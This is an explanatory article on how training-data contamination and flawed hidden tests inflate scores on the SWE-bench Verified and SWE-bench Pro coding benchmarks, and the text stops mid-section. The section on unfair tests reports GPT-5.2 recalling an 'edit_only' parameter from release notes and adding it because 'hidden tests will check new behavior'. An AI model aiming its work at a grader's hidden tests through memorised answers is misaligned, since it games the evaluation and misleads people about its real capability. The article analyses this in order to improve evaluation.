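# How contaminated tasks inflate coding benchmark scores, from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

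## The two benchmarks and what contamination means

The benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro measure whether an AI system can repair or extend existing software. Their tasks come from real software projects, in which someone reported a fault or wanted a new feature and a programmer then changed the code. The AI system gets the code from before that change and has to write its own change, which a computer grades by running tests. AI companies quote their scores when they release new models, and OpenAI has also used the scores to judge how autonomously its models can work.

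Most of these projects are open source, so anyone can read the code, the report and the accepted fix on the web. AI companies train their models on text and code from the web, so a model's training data may include a task or its answer. The model's score may then overstate how well it would do on software it wasn't trained on.

### From issue to grade

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores its files as a series of saved versions called commits. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users report problems as issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The project's maintainers merge the changes they accept. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into a test. Each task pairs an issue with the merged pull request that resolved it.

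They split the pull request by file path. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the tests, and all other edits became the gold patch, the original human-written fix that serves as the reference solution. (A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.) The AI system sees the issue text and the repository at the commit before the fix, but not the gold patch or the tests, which are therefore called hidden tests.

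OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. It quotes the line that fails and the error message, which means that the function tried to read the variable `kern` before it had a value. A system would open the file that defines `kernS`, find the route through the function on which `kern` never gets a value, and edit the code, perhaps by setting the variable earlier or skipping the line that reads it. It would then submit the edit as a patch.

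The rest is up to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, limits and an environment, and grades its work. (Many sources call it a scaffold.) Grading a SWE-bench task takes four steps:

1. The harness restores the repository to the commit before the fix and installs the software.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the submitted patch. If the patch does not fit the files, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the task scores zero.
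4. It runs the tests and checks the results against a stored list of the tests that must pass.

That list holds two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. In the SymPy task, the new test is a single line asserting that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, so they catch a patch that fixes the crash but breaks something else. A submission solves the task only if every test of both kinds passes. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved, which is called Pass@1 when the system attempts each task once.

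The procedure does not test how the system arrived at its patch, so a fix that the model recalled from its training data earns the same grade as one it worked out from the code.

The SymPy example is not unusually small. Across the tasks that Jimenez and colleagues collected, the median issue is 140 words long and the median gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. Finding those lines is part of the difficulty, since the median repository has nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. Grading typically uses one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

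### How 2,294 issues became 500

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 repositories among the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and collected about 93,000 pull requests from them. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files, which left 11,407. Then they installed each version of the software and ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch. They kept a task if the installation worked and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests called a function or class that first appeared in the gold patch, since a solver could not guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks, of which 850 came from Django, a framework for building websites, and only 11 from Flask, a smaller web framework.

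These filters could establish that the gold patch passed the tests, but not that a competent programmer who had only the issue text would pass them too. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user points out that a function accepts a setting called `copy` and then ignores it, and asks whether he is missing something. The issue doesn't mention a warning, but the hidden test requires the function to issue one saying that the setting is obsolete, in the exact wording that the maintainers settled on while discussing the pull request.

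To weed out such cases, OpenAI worked with the creators of SWE-bench and 93 software developers experienced in Python. The developers reviewed 1,699 tasks picked at random from the 2,294, with three people separately rating each task. They rated two things on a scale from 0 to 3: how unclear the issue text left the problem, and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task. By these ratings, 38.3% of the tasks had an unclear description and 61.1% had unfair tests. With other defects included, 68.3% were removed. OpenAI acknowledged that such a strict rule would also discard sound tasks.

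About 540 tasks remained. To make the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that reviewers thought would take a programmer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random. The benchmark still leans towards short tasks. Reviewers estimated that 196 would take under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

"Verified" means that people checked the tasks for clarity and fairness. The reviewers did not consider whether a model might already have seen a task, and selecting the 500 tasks did not make this less likely, because they come from the same famous public repositories. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated on these tasks.

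To guard against contamination, Jimenez and colleagues proposed to keep adding tasks from after each model's training date. They also compared how models did on tasks from before and after the start of 2023. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2, the best of the models, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Because the gaps were small, they concluded that models were unlikely to succeed just by reproducing a later version of the repository. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023, but the result is weak evidence about later ones, because memorization could have inflated scores this low only slightly.

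### How Scale AI built Pro

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The tasks require larger changes than those in Verified, with gold patches averaging 107 lines across four files. The public tasks cover Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python. No repository contributes more than 100 tasks, so familiarity with any one project does little to raise a model's score.

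SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from pairs of consecutive commits, so a task doesn't need a matching issue and pull request. In each pair, the newer commit fixes a bug or adds a feature, and new tests fail on the older version and pass on the newer one. As in SWE-bench, the changes to test files became the hidden tests and the remaining changes became the gold patch. The builders ran each set of tests three times to drop those that gave inconsistent results, and human reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

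Commits often come with very little explanation. One commit message in the paper reads, in full, "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". From this and the surrounding material, Scale's writers made a report describing which address-book files the program fails to import, how to reproduce the failure and what should happen instead. They added a list of requirements to such problem statements and, where the tests call new functions or classes, an interface that gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. In a task from Open Library, a catalogue of books run by the Internet Archive, the program has to look up missing book details in Google Books. One requirement is that the program must log a warning and skip the entry if Google Books returns more than one result for a book's number. The interface lists functions such as `fetch_google_book` because the tests call them by name.

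This addresses the problem with the scikit-learn task, because the task description is supposed to include any detail that a test depends on. Deng and colleagues concede that the descriptions may specify more than a working programmer would be told.

Problem statements that Scale's staff rewrote in 2025 cannot be in an older model's training data, but the gold patches and tests can be if they come from a public repository.

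Scale divided the tasks into three splits, which differ in what an outsider can get at:

| Split of Pro | Tasks | Repositories | Underlying code | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | public, copyleft licence | public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | public, copyleft licence | private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | private, from startups | private |

Scale publishes results for the public and commercial splits. It keeps the held-out split in reserve so that, if a model becomes suspiciously good at the public tasks, Scale can test it on similar tasks that nobody outside the company has seen.

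The licences in the table are part of the defence against contamination. Eight of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench carry permissive licences (BSD, MIT or Apache), which let anyone reuse the code in a closed commercial product. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes software built from the code to release that software under the same terms. A company that wants to keep its product closed therefore has a reason to avoid such code, and Deng and colleagues expected AI developers to leave it out of their training data for the same reason. Scale Labs' web page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, calls the licence a "legal deterrent".

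The licences do not deter developers who ignore them or who believe that training on the code does not trigger their conditions. Even a developer who filters carefully may miss copies. *AgentSeal*, an audit of how widely Pro's public material has spread, points out that a legal barrier does not necessarily keep code out of training data, because public code spreads through forks (copies that other programmers develop further), mirrors and other projects that include it. Deng and colleagues base their argument on the licences and do not measure whether any model had seen the code.

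The commercial split is much better protected because its code is private. The held-out split falls in between. Its task descriptions are secret, but its repositories are as open to web crawlers as those of the public split. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this derivative contamination, meaning that the benchmark never leaked but its source material is in the training data. So if a model did equally well on the public and held-out splits, that would show that the published task descriptions had not helped it much, but not that the code was new to it.

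### Repositories, issues, patches and tests

Contamination means that a model's training data included the statement, solution or tests of a task later used to evaluate it. Such a task is exposed for that model, but it can still be new to a model whose training data predate the fix.

Contamination is separate from task quality, a distinction that *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) emphasizes. A task with excellent tests can still have its solution in the training data, and improving the tests doesn't change that. A brand-new task can also have weak tests or be as badly written as an old one.

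"The model has seen the task" can mean several things. A very short Django fix, reproduced in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), helps to tell them apart. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. This happens because the pattern that every username must match ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. In two places, the gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

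Training on Django's repository as it stood before the fix exposes a model to the file and the faulty pattern, but not to the answer. This gives it roughly the familiarity of a programmer who has worked on Django. Training on a later copy exposes it to the same file with `\Z` already in it, and probably to the tests as well, since the maintainers merge a pull request's tests along with its fix. The later copy therefore contains the answer, but does not connect those two characters with a complaint about usernames.

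This second kind of exposure is probably very common. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of code models prefer recent copies of repositories, which contain years of past fixes. The paper checked six bug-fixing benchmarks against The Stack v2, the largest public collection of training code. More than 85% of the benchmarks' repositories were in the collection, and more than half of the gold patches were still present in the repositories' code. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the corresponding figures for their models are unknown.

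Reading the issue text in advance helps a model little by itself, since the harness provides that text anyway. The GitHub page can help more, because its discussion may continue past the point where the benchmark's builders cut it off, and it may link to the pull request. The gold patch in its original form, a list of removed and added lines, shows both the bug and the fix. Having seen the tests helps most when they require something the issue leaves out. For example, even a skilled programmer couldn't work out the exact warning that scikit-learn's test requires, but a model that remembered the test could write it.

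A model also may not be able to recall everything it read in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests recall by giving a model the identifier of a task from Verified and a few fragments of the issue, with no access to the repository. It sorts what the model recalls into four levels: nothing useful, the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or actual lines of the patch or tests. A model could have trained on the complete gold patch and reach only the second level, but it would still start the task knowing where to look.

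### Run-time leakage and inflation

Run-time leakage is access to the known answer during the test, through the environment or the web. For example, the copies of repositories that Jimenez and colleagues made for SWE-bench preserve each project's full history, so unless the harness removes the later commits, the fix may be in the folder where the system works. Angulo and colleagues count this as a type of contamination but stress that it differs from the other types. Exposure in training depends on the benchmark and the training data, and it stays the same however often the test is repeated. Run-time leakage depends on the individual run. The same model can find the answer under one harness and be unable to reach it under another, so the builders of a benchmark cannot guarantee that leakage won't occur. The two problems also need separate remedies. Keeping tasks out of the training data prevents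 exposure in training, while preventing run-time leakage requires measures such as removing later commits and cutting off the web.

Exposure matters to a reader of scores only as far as it changes them. Inflation is the reported score minus the score that the same model would get had it seen none of the tasks:

inflation = reported score − score without exposure

Suppose a model solves 400 of Verified's 500 tasks, a score of 80%, but without exposure to any of them would have solved only 370 of those 400 and no others. It would then have scored 74%, so the inflation is 6 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the number of tasks the model had seen. Even if it had seen all 500, seeing the 370 it could have solved anyway added nothing to its score. Nobody can remove a finished model's knowledge of the 500 tasks while leaving everything else in place, so the score without exposure has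 to be estimated, and different kinds of evidence lead to different ways of estimating it.

### Adoption and withdrawal

OpenAI released Verified on 13 August 2024, and it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. Scale AI published Pro on 19 September 2025. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because models had seen its tasks in training and many of its tests rejected correct fixes. It recommended the public split of Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, also uses Pro, and charts leading models' results in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it gave as its reason that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and did not cite contamination.

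## How contaminated tasks raise a score and reorder models

How much exposure inflates a score depends on how many tasks the model met in training and how much better it does on them as a result. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *c* is the share of the benchmark's tasks that are exposed.
- *q* is the share of the exposed tasks that the model solves.
- *u* is the share of those same tasks that it would have solved had it never seen them.
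- *r* is the share of the remaining tasks that it solves.

The reported score is the average of *q* and *r*, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. Putting *u* in place of *q* gives the score without exposure, and the difference between the two is the inflation:

reported score = cq + (1 − c)r

score without exposure = cu + (1 − c)r

inflation = c(q − u)

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and 150 of them were in a model's training data, so *c* is 0.30. The model solves 95% of those 150 but would have solved only half of them without that exposure. It solves 60% of the other 350. Its reported score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 70.5%. Without exposure it would have scored 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 57%, so contamination raised its score by 13.5 percentage points.

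The gain on exposed tasks, *q* − *u*, is at most 1, so the inflation is at most *c*. With 30% of tasks exposed, the inflation reaches 30 points only if the model would have failed every exposed task and now solves them all. If the model would have solved half of them anyway, as in the example, the inflation is at most 15 points. At the example's gain of 0.45, an inflation of 20 points requires 0.20 / 0.45, or about 44%, of the tasks to be exposed.

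These limits help in judging large rises. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that scores on Pro's public split climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a model able to solve 23.3% of the tasks reached 80.3% only by remembering answers, it would need to have seen about 74% of the benchmark in training, even if it solved every task it had seen. Exposure could easily explain part of such a rise, but would have to be very widespread to explain all of it.

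### How much a model gains from exposure

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured the gain directly by giving four models extra training on the published wording of a hundred school maths questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points relative to questions left out of the training, so *q* − *u* was about 0.25. The models also gained 19 points on paraphrases they had not been trained on.

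A model trained on text that includes a task only once among trillions of words may gain much less. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as well as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. Long solutions were harder to reproduce, especially when words were sampled more randomly. This suggests a two-character Django fix is easier to recall than a typical gold patch from Pro, which runs to about a hundred lines. But the largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the thresholds probably don't apply to current systems.

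The gain also depends on *u* and can be largest on tasks that a model has almost no chance of solving unaided, like the scikit-learn task with the unstated warning.

All of this assumes that seeing some tasks does not help with the others, which is not always true. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on half of a set of 120 arithmetic questions. One of them became about two points better at the published wording relative to fresh wordings, and the improvement was no larger on the 60 questions it had trained on than on the other 60. It had apparently picked up the style of the whole set. When this happens, *r* is inflated too. If *r*₀ is the rate on the remaining tasks without any exposure, the full formula is:

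inflation = c(q − u) + (1 − c)(r − r₀)

If the 60% in the worked example would have been 58% without spillover, the inflation is 14.9 points instead of 13.5. With spillover, the total inflation can exceed *c*.

### Scoring only the unexposed tasks

Dropping the exposed tasks and recalculating the score can misstate the inflation. In the worked example, this clean-subset score is *r*, or 60%, but the score without exposure was 57%. The clean-subset score is higher because the exposed tasks were harder for this model: without exposure, it would have solved 50% of them, against 60% of the rest. Dropping them therefore makes the benchmark easier. An evaluator who compared 70.5% with 60% would put the inflation at 10.5 points instead of 13.5.

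If the exposed tasks were easier than the rest, and the model would have solved 70% of them unaided, the score without exposure would be 63% and the inflation only 7.5 points. The evaluator would still see 95% on the exposed tasks, 60% on the others and 70.5% overall. The gap between the reported score and the clean-subset score is c(q − r), which equals the inflation only if the exposed tasks are as hard as the rest.

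Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) report real values for most of these quantities in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched two public collections of training data, the Stack and the Pile, for the solutions to two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. They counted a task as contaminated if a program in the collection perfectly matched the solution's text or structure. For StarCoderBase-15.5B, a model trained on the Stack, 104 of MBPP's 500 tasks were contaminated. The model solved 71.2% of those and 33.8% of the rest, for 41.6% overall. Its clean-subset score is therefore 7.8 points lower than its reported score.

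To check whether the 104 tasks were just easy, they used CodeGen-NL-16B, a model trained on the Pile, which contained only two of the 104 solutions. It solved 19.6% of all the tasks but only 11.5% of the 104, so the 104 were probably harder than average and the 7.8-point estimate of inflation is probably too low. CodeGen-NL did about half as well on the 104 as on the rest. If StarCoderBase would have done the same without exposure, *u* would be about 18% and the inflation about 11 points. Apart from any spillover, the inflation could be at most 14.8 points, if *u* were zero.

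The count of 104 may be too high, since one of the perfect matches paired a program that counts positive numbers with one that counts numbers of zero or below. It may also be too low, because the search covered only part of the training data.

On HumanEval, StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the 31 tasks it had seen and 22.6% of the other 133. The check with a second model works less well there, because 16 of the 31 solutions were in the Pile too.

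### Earlier comparisons by AI developers

AI developers have published clean-subset scores since at least 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported them because a bug had left some test questions in the training data and retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI flagged any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and rescored the model on the rest. Most benchmark scores changed very little. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, OpenAI flagged 29% of the questions, and the score fell by 3 points without them. But the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, fell by a similar amount, so OpenAI suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier.

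Sometimes the clean subset is too small or too unusual to be very useful. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports a score of 33.0 on the clean questions in the reading test DROP and 22.4 overall. Only 61 of the 9,536 questions were clean, so the gap is weak evidence that exposure lowers scores.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that 25% of HumanEval was in the model's training data. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full benchmark and 65.6% with those tasks removed. On the school and professional exams in the same report, removing contaminated questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results.

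In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of searching training data on 13 benchmarks. They concluded that developers had underestimated the effect of contamination in many prominent model releases, probably because their searches missed exposed questions. They called the difference between the full score and the clean-subset score the "estimated performance gain". They also noted that a comparison made after training can only show a correlation.

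Meta adopted their method for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It found that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, but that this had virtually no effect on the score. HumanEval and MBPP overlapped so much with the training data that Meta could not usefully estimate the effect. For each benchmark, Meta chose the cut-off that gave the largest significant gap in scores. This may help find tasks where exposure matters, but it can also select tasks that are merely easier.

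### When models change places

Inflation can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Suppose that models A and B both gain 0.45 on exposed tasks, as in the worked example:

| Model | Score without exposure | Share of tasks exposed | Inflation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 4.5 points | 64.5% |
| B | 55% | 30% | 13.5 points | 68.5% |

B now leads by four points, although it is five points worse. The order flips whenever the weaker model's score is inflated more than the stronger model's by an amount larger than the gap in ability. Here, B would tie with A once its exposed share exceeded A's by about 11 percentage points.

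If both models had been trained on 30% of the tasks and gained equally, A would score 73.5% and B 68.5%, so A would still lead by five points. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, call this uniform contamination and distinguish it from differential contamination, which helps some models more than others. They compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, none of them about software. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. In a simulation, they had to raise the accuracy of half the models by about 16 points on half the questions before the ranking changed much.

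Those 47 models differ widely in ability, however, so only large changes in their scores would reorder them. Neighbouring models near the top of a coding leaderboard may be a single task apart, so a very small change can reverse their order.

Even with equal exposure, contamination inflates a weaker model's score more, because a stronger model would have solved more of the exposed tasks anyway. If two models have memorized the same 30% of the tasks equally well, only the other 70% can separate them, and a five-point lead spread evenly over the tasks shrinks to 3.5 points. The effect is strongest when scores are close to 100%. Two models that would have scored 95% and 90% can gain at most 5 and 10 points, and if both end up at about 99%, chance decides which comes first.

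The top scores on Verified are already close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the task-by-task results of 134 submissions and found that the top two had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 and all failed the same 51, which leaves 164 tasks that can affect their order. Liu and colleagues checked for signs of contamination and found that the leaders did not tend to do better on older tasks. This is weak evidence against contamination, because all of Verified's tasks date from 2023 or earlier, and systems submitted in 2025 could have seen any of them in training.

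### Sampling error

A score would be uncertain even without contamination, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. If *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For Verified and the public split of Pro, that gives these margins in percentage points:

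| Score | Verified (500 tasks) | Pro, public split (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±4.4 | ±3.6 |
| 70% | ±4.0 | ±3.3 |
| 80% | ±3.5 | ±2.9 |
| 90% | ±2.6 | ±2.2 |

In the worked example, the interval around 70.5% runs from about 66.5% to 74.5%, well above the 57% that the model would have scored without exposure. The interval reflects only chance in which tasks were chosen. Adding more tasks would narrow it, but if 30% of the new tasks were also exposed, the inflation would stay the same.

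An evaluator who compares two models on different sets of tasks has to allow for luck in both scores. For two scores near 80% on 500 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference is about ±5 points. If both models attempt the same tasks, much of that luck cancels out, since an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. The evaluator can then make a paired comparison, which leaves out the tasks that both models solved or both failed and counts how many of the rest each model solved.

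Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring submissions in the top thirty on Verified typically finished one task apart, with 61 tasks that one solved and the other didn't. A statistically significant lead would require one of them to solve at least 39 of those 61, for a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs had a significant gap. A rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives almost the same answer. On many benchmarks, including Verified, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, so the margins in the table are also a rough guide to differences between models. By that guide, B's four-point lead over A on 500 tasks would be borderline.

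Some of this error arises because models don't solve the same tasks every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several combinations of model and harness ten times each on Verified. With nothing changed between runs, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The margins in the table already include this variation for a model that attempts each task once, and averaging several runs reduces it.

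The table also treats tasks as independent, but a model that knows Django well will tend to do well on all the Django tasks. Miller shows that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error, as it did on one reading test with many questions about each passage. Verified draws on at most 12 repositories and Pro's public split on 11, so the real margins are probably wider than those in the table.

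## Audits of the tasks and their tests

Hidden tests can also make a score wrong by misjudging patches. They lower the score when they reject a correct fix and raise it when they accept an incomplete one. Bad tests increase the effect of contamination, because a model that has memorized the fix can meet requirements missing from the task description, like the exact warning in the scikit-learn task.

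### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Another team checked each problem an engineer flagged.

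The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had overly strict tests, which reject correct fixes because they demand an unstated implementation detail. OpenAI called these narrow tests at the time.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) were underspecified, meaning that the tests check behaviour that the description never asks for. OpenAI called these wide tests.
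- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other flaws.

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test comes from the task pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code, and its component pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add a type hint to state what type of value a variable should hold, as in `a: str = None`, where `str` means text. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse ignores these hints and asks for the diagram to show `a : String`. A solver would find where pyreverse works out a variable's type and make it read the hint.

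Pylint's maintainers did this by writing a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden test file imports that function, but the description never mentions it. If a submitted patch reads the hints correctly but has no function called `get_annotation`, Python stops with an error at the import and never runs the tests below it, so the patch fails however good its diagrams are. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the three reviewers of 2024 caught this one.

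The underspecified example, sympy-18199, concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. It looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a solution for `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, because 0⁵ and 17*17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. Someone attempting the task would add a check for this case.

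The maintainers' pull request resolved three issues and also extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The task description contains only the issue about zero, while the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI picked tasks that o3 tended to fail, so its audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct fixes, but not tests that accept wrong ones. A task with very weak tests would probably have been among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, and OpenAI did not review those.

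*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined patches by a GPT-4-based agent that passed the tests in the original SWE-bench. In about a third of the cases, the issue or its comments already stated the solution, and in nearly another third the tests were too weak to show that the patch was right. A solution in the issue text makes a task easier, but it is not contamination, because every model receives it with the task.

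In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, that had passed Verified's tests. They also reviewed gold patches for comparison. The maintainers would have rejected many of the models' patches, though some of those may have worked, since a maintainer can also reject working code for being badly written. The study assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks earlier, suggests that this assumption is unsafe for the 82 flawed tasks.

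### How memory gets a model past an unfair test

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them was django-14725. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which stops a web form from creating new records, but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for a parameter of that name.

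In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and inferred that the code it had been given might date from just before then. It decided to add the parameter itself, noting that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI traced this information to Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version.

The model already had the issue and the code, so it needed only a name and didn't have to remember the gold patch or the tests. It could get that name from one line of the release notes, which a developer might well have left in the training data even after carefully deleting every gold patch and test file.

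Knowing about `edit_only` helps anyone who works with Django today. That knowledge inflates the score because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model can add features that don't exist yet, which have no release notes.

In the terms used earlier, *u* is close to 0 on a task like this and *q* can be close to 1, so remembering one can add almost a whole task to a model's score. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, they inflated its score by 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on Verified had risen in six months. But OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of the 31, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the others by guessing well. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified "increasingly" reflect exposure is plausible, but its article does not measure the effect. It says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but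 not how much more likely.

Unfair tests alone would not change the models' ranking if every model failed all 82 flawed tasks. But a model that passed half of those tasks from memory would score 8.2 percentage points higher than an equally able model that had memorized none.

### Scores above the ceiling on Verified

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos later scored 93.9%, above what looks like a natural ceiling for a model without contamination. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or Anthropic had got its score "through some shady means".

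It's possible to work out how many flawed tasks a model must have solved. If *s* is the share of the other 418 tasks that it solves and *f* is the share of the 82 flawed ones, then:

score = 0.836s + 0.164f

For a score of 93.9%, this gives:

| Share of the other 418 tasks solved | Share of the 82 flawed tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 98% | 73% |
| 95% | 88% |

Even if Mythos solved every other task, it must also have solved nearly two-thirds of those that OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible". Memorization could explain this, in which case at least 10 points of its score came from tasks that it could not have solved without exposure.

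However, a task that is "extremely difficult" can still be possible to solve. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of writing a function called `get_annotation`, especially if they are good at imitating a project's style. A very thorough solver might also extend `nthroot_mod` to other moduli without being asked. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks because o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs, so o3 may have solved some of them in many of those runs.

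The results that Liu and colleagues analysed confirm that systems can pass many of these tests. The ten best submissions all failed the same 51 tasks, but at least one of them solved each of the other 449. Even if all 51 were among the 82 flawed tasks, at least 31 flawed tasks were solved. (The match with GPT-5.2's 31 tasks is a coincidence.) But those systems could also have seen the fixes in training, so this doesn't show that a model could pass the tests without remembering the fixes.

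OpenAI's count may also be too high for this purpose because it includes tasks that are very hard, but not impossible, to pass. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, puts the error rate at 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. At that rate, 25 to 50 tasks would have errors and the maximum score would be 90–95%. Mythos's score would fit under a 95% ceiling.

A score above 84% is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but not proof of it. Someone who knew which 82 tasks OpenAI meant could check how each model solved them, but, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI has not published its labels.

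### From one flawed benchmark to another

OpenAI recommended Pro in place of Verified mainly because models could recall much less about Pro's tasks when prompted. It conceded that Pro was "not perfect", but reported no audit of Pro's tests.

Two weeks earlier, Scale had already announced on SWE-bench Pro's repository page that it had removed some tests that were out of date or that it had never meant to include. Some of them required the year to be 2025, so from January 2026 they would have failed any patch.

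The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to follow it. The post reports that, in an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks done with Claude's help, the tests often barely checked the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass.

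Another test requires the wrong answer. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The number 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so the correct result is true, but the test expects false. The programmer who added the operator mistakenly made it return true when the value is in the list, and wrote a test to match. The project later fixed the mistake, but Scale took its test from the earlier commit. A model that follows the instructions will fail this test, but it could pass by reproducing the faulty code from memory.

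The post also criticizes the lists of requirements that Scale's writers added to the tasks to make strict tests fair. The lists often go well beyond what the tests check. In a task from the email service Tutanota, for example, a solver could ignore several listed details and still pass.

A commenter on the post later audited all the tasks and judged 15–24% of them unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests required details such as an exact class name. The commenter reported the problem on the benchmark's repository page and got no answer.

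### OpenAI's audit of Pro

OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. OpenAI says an automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

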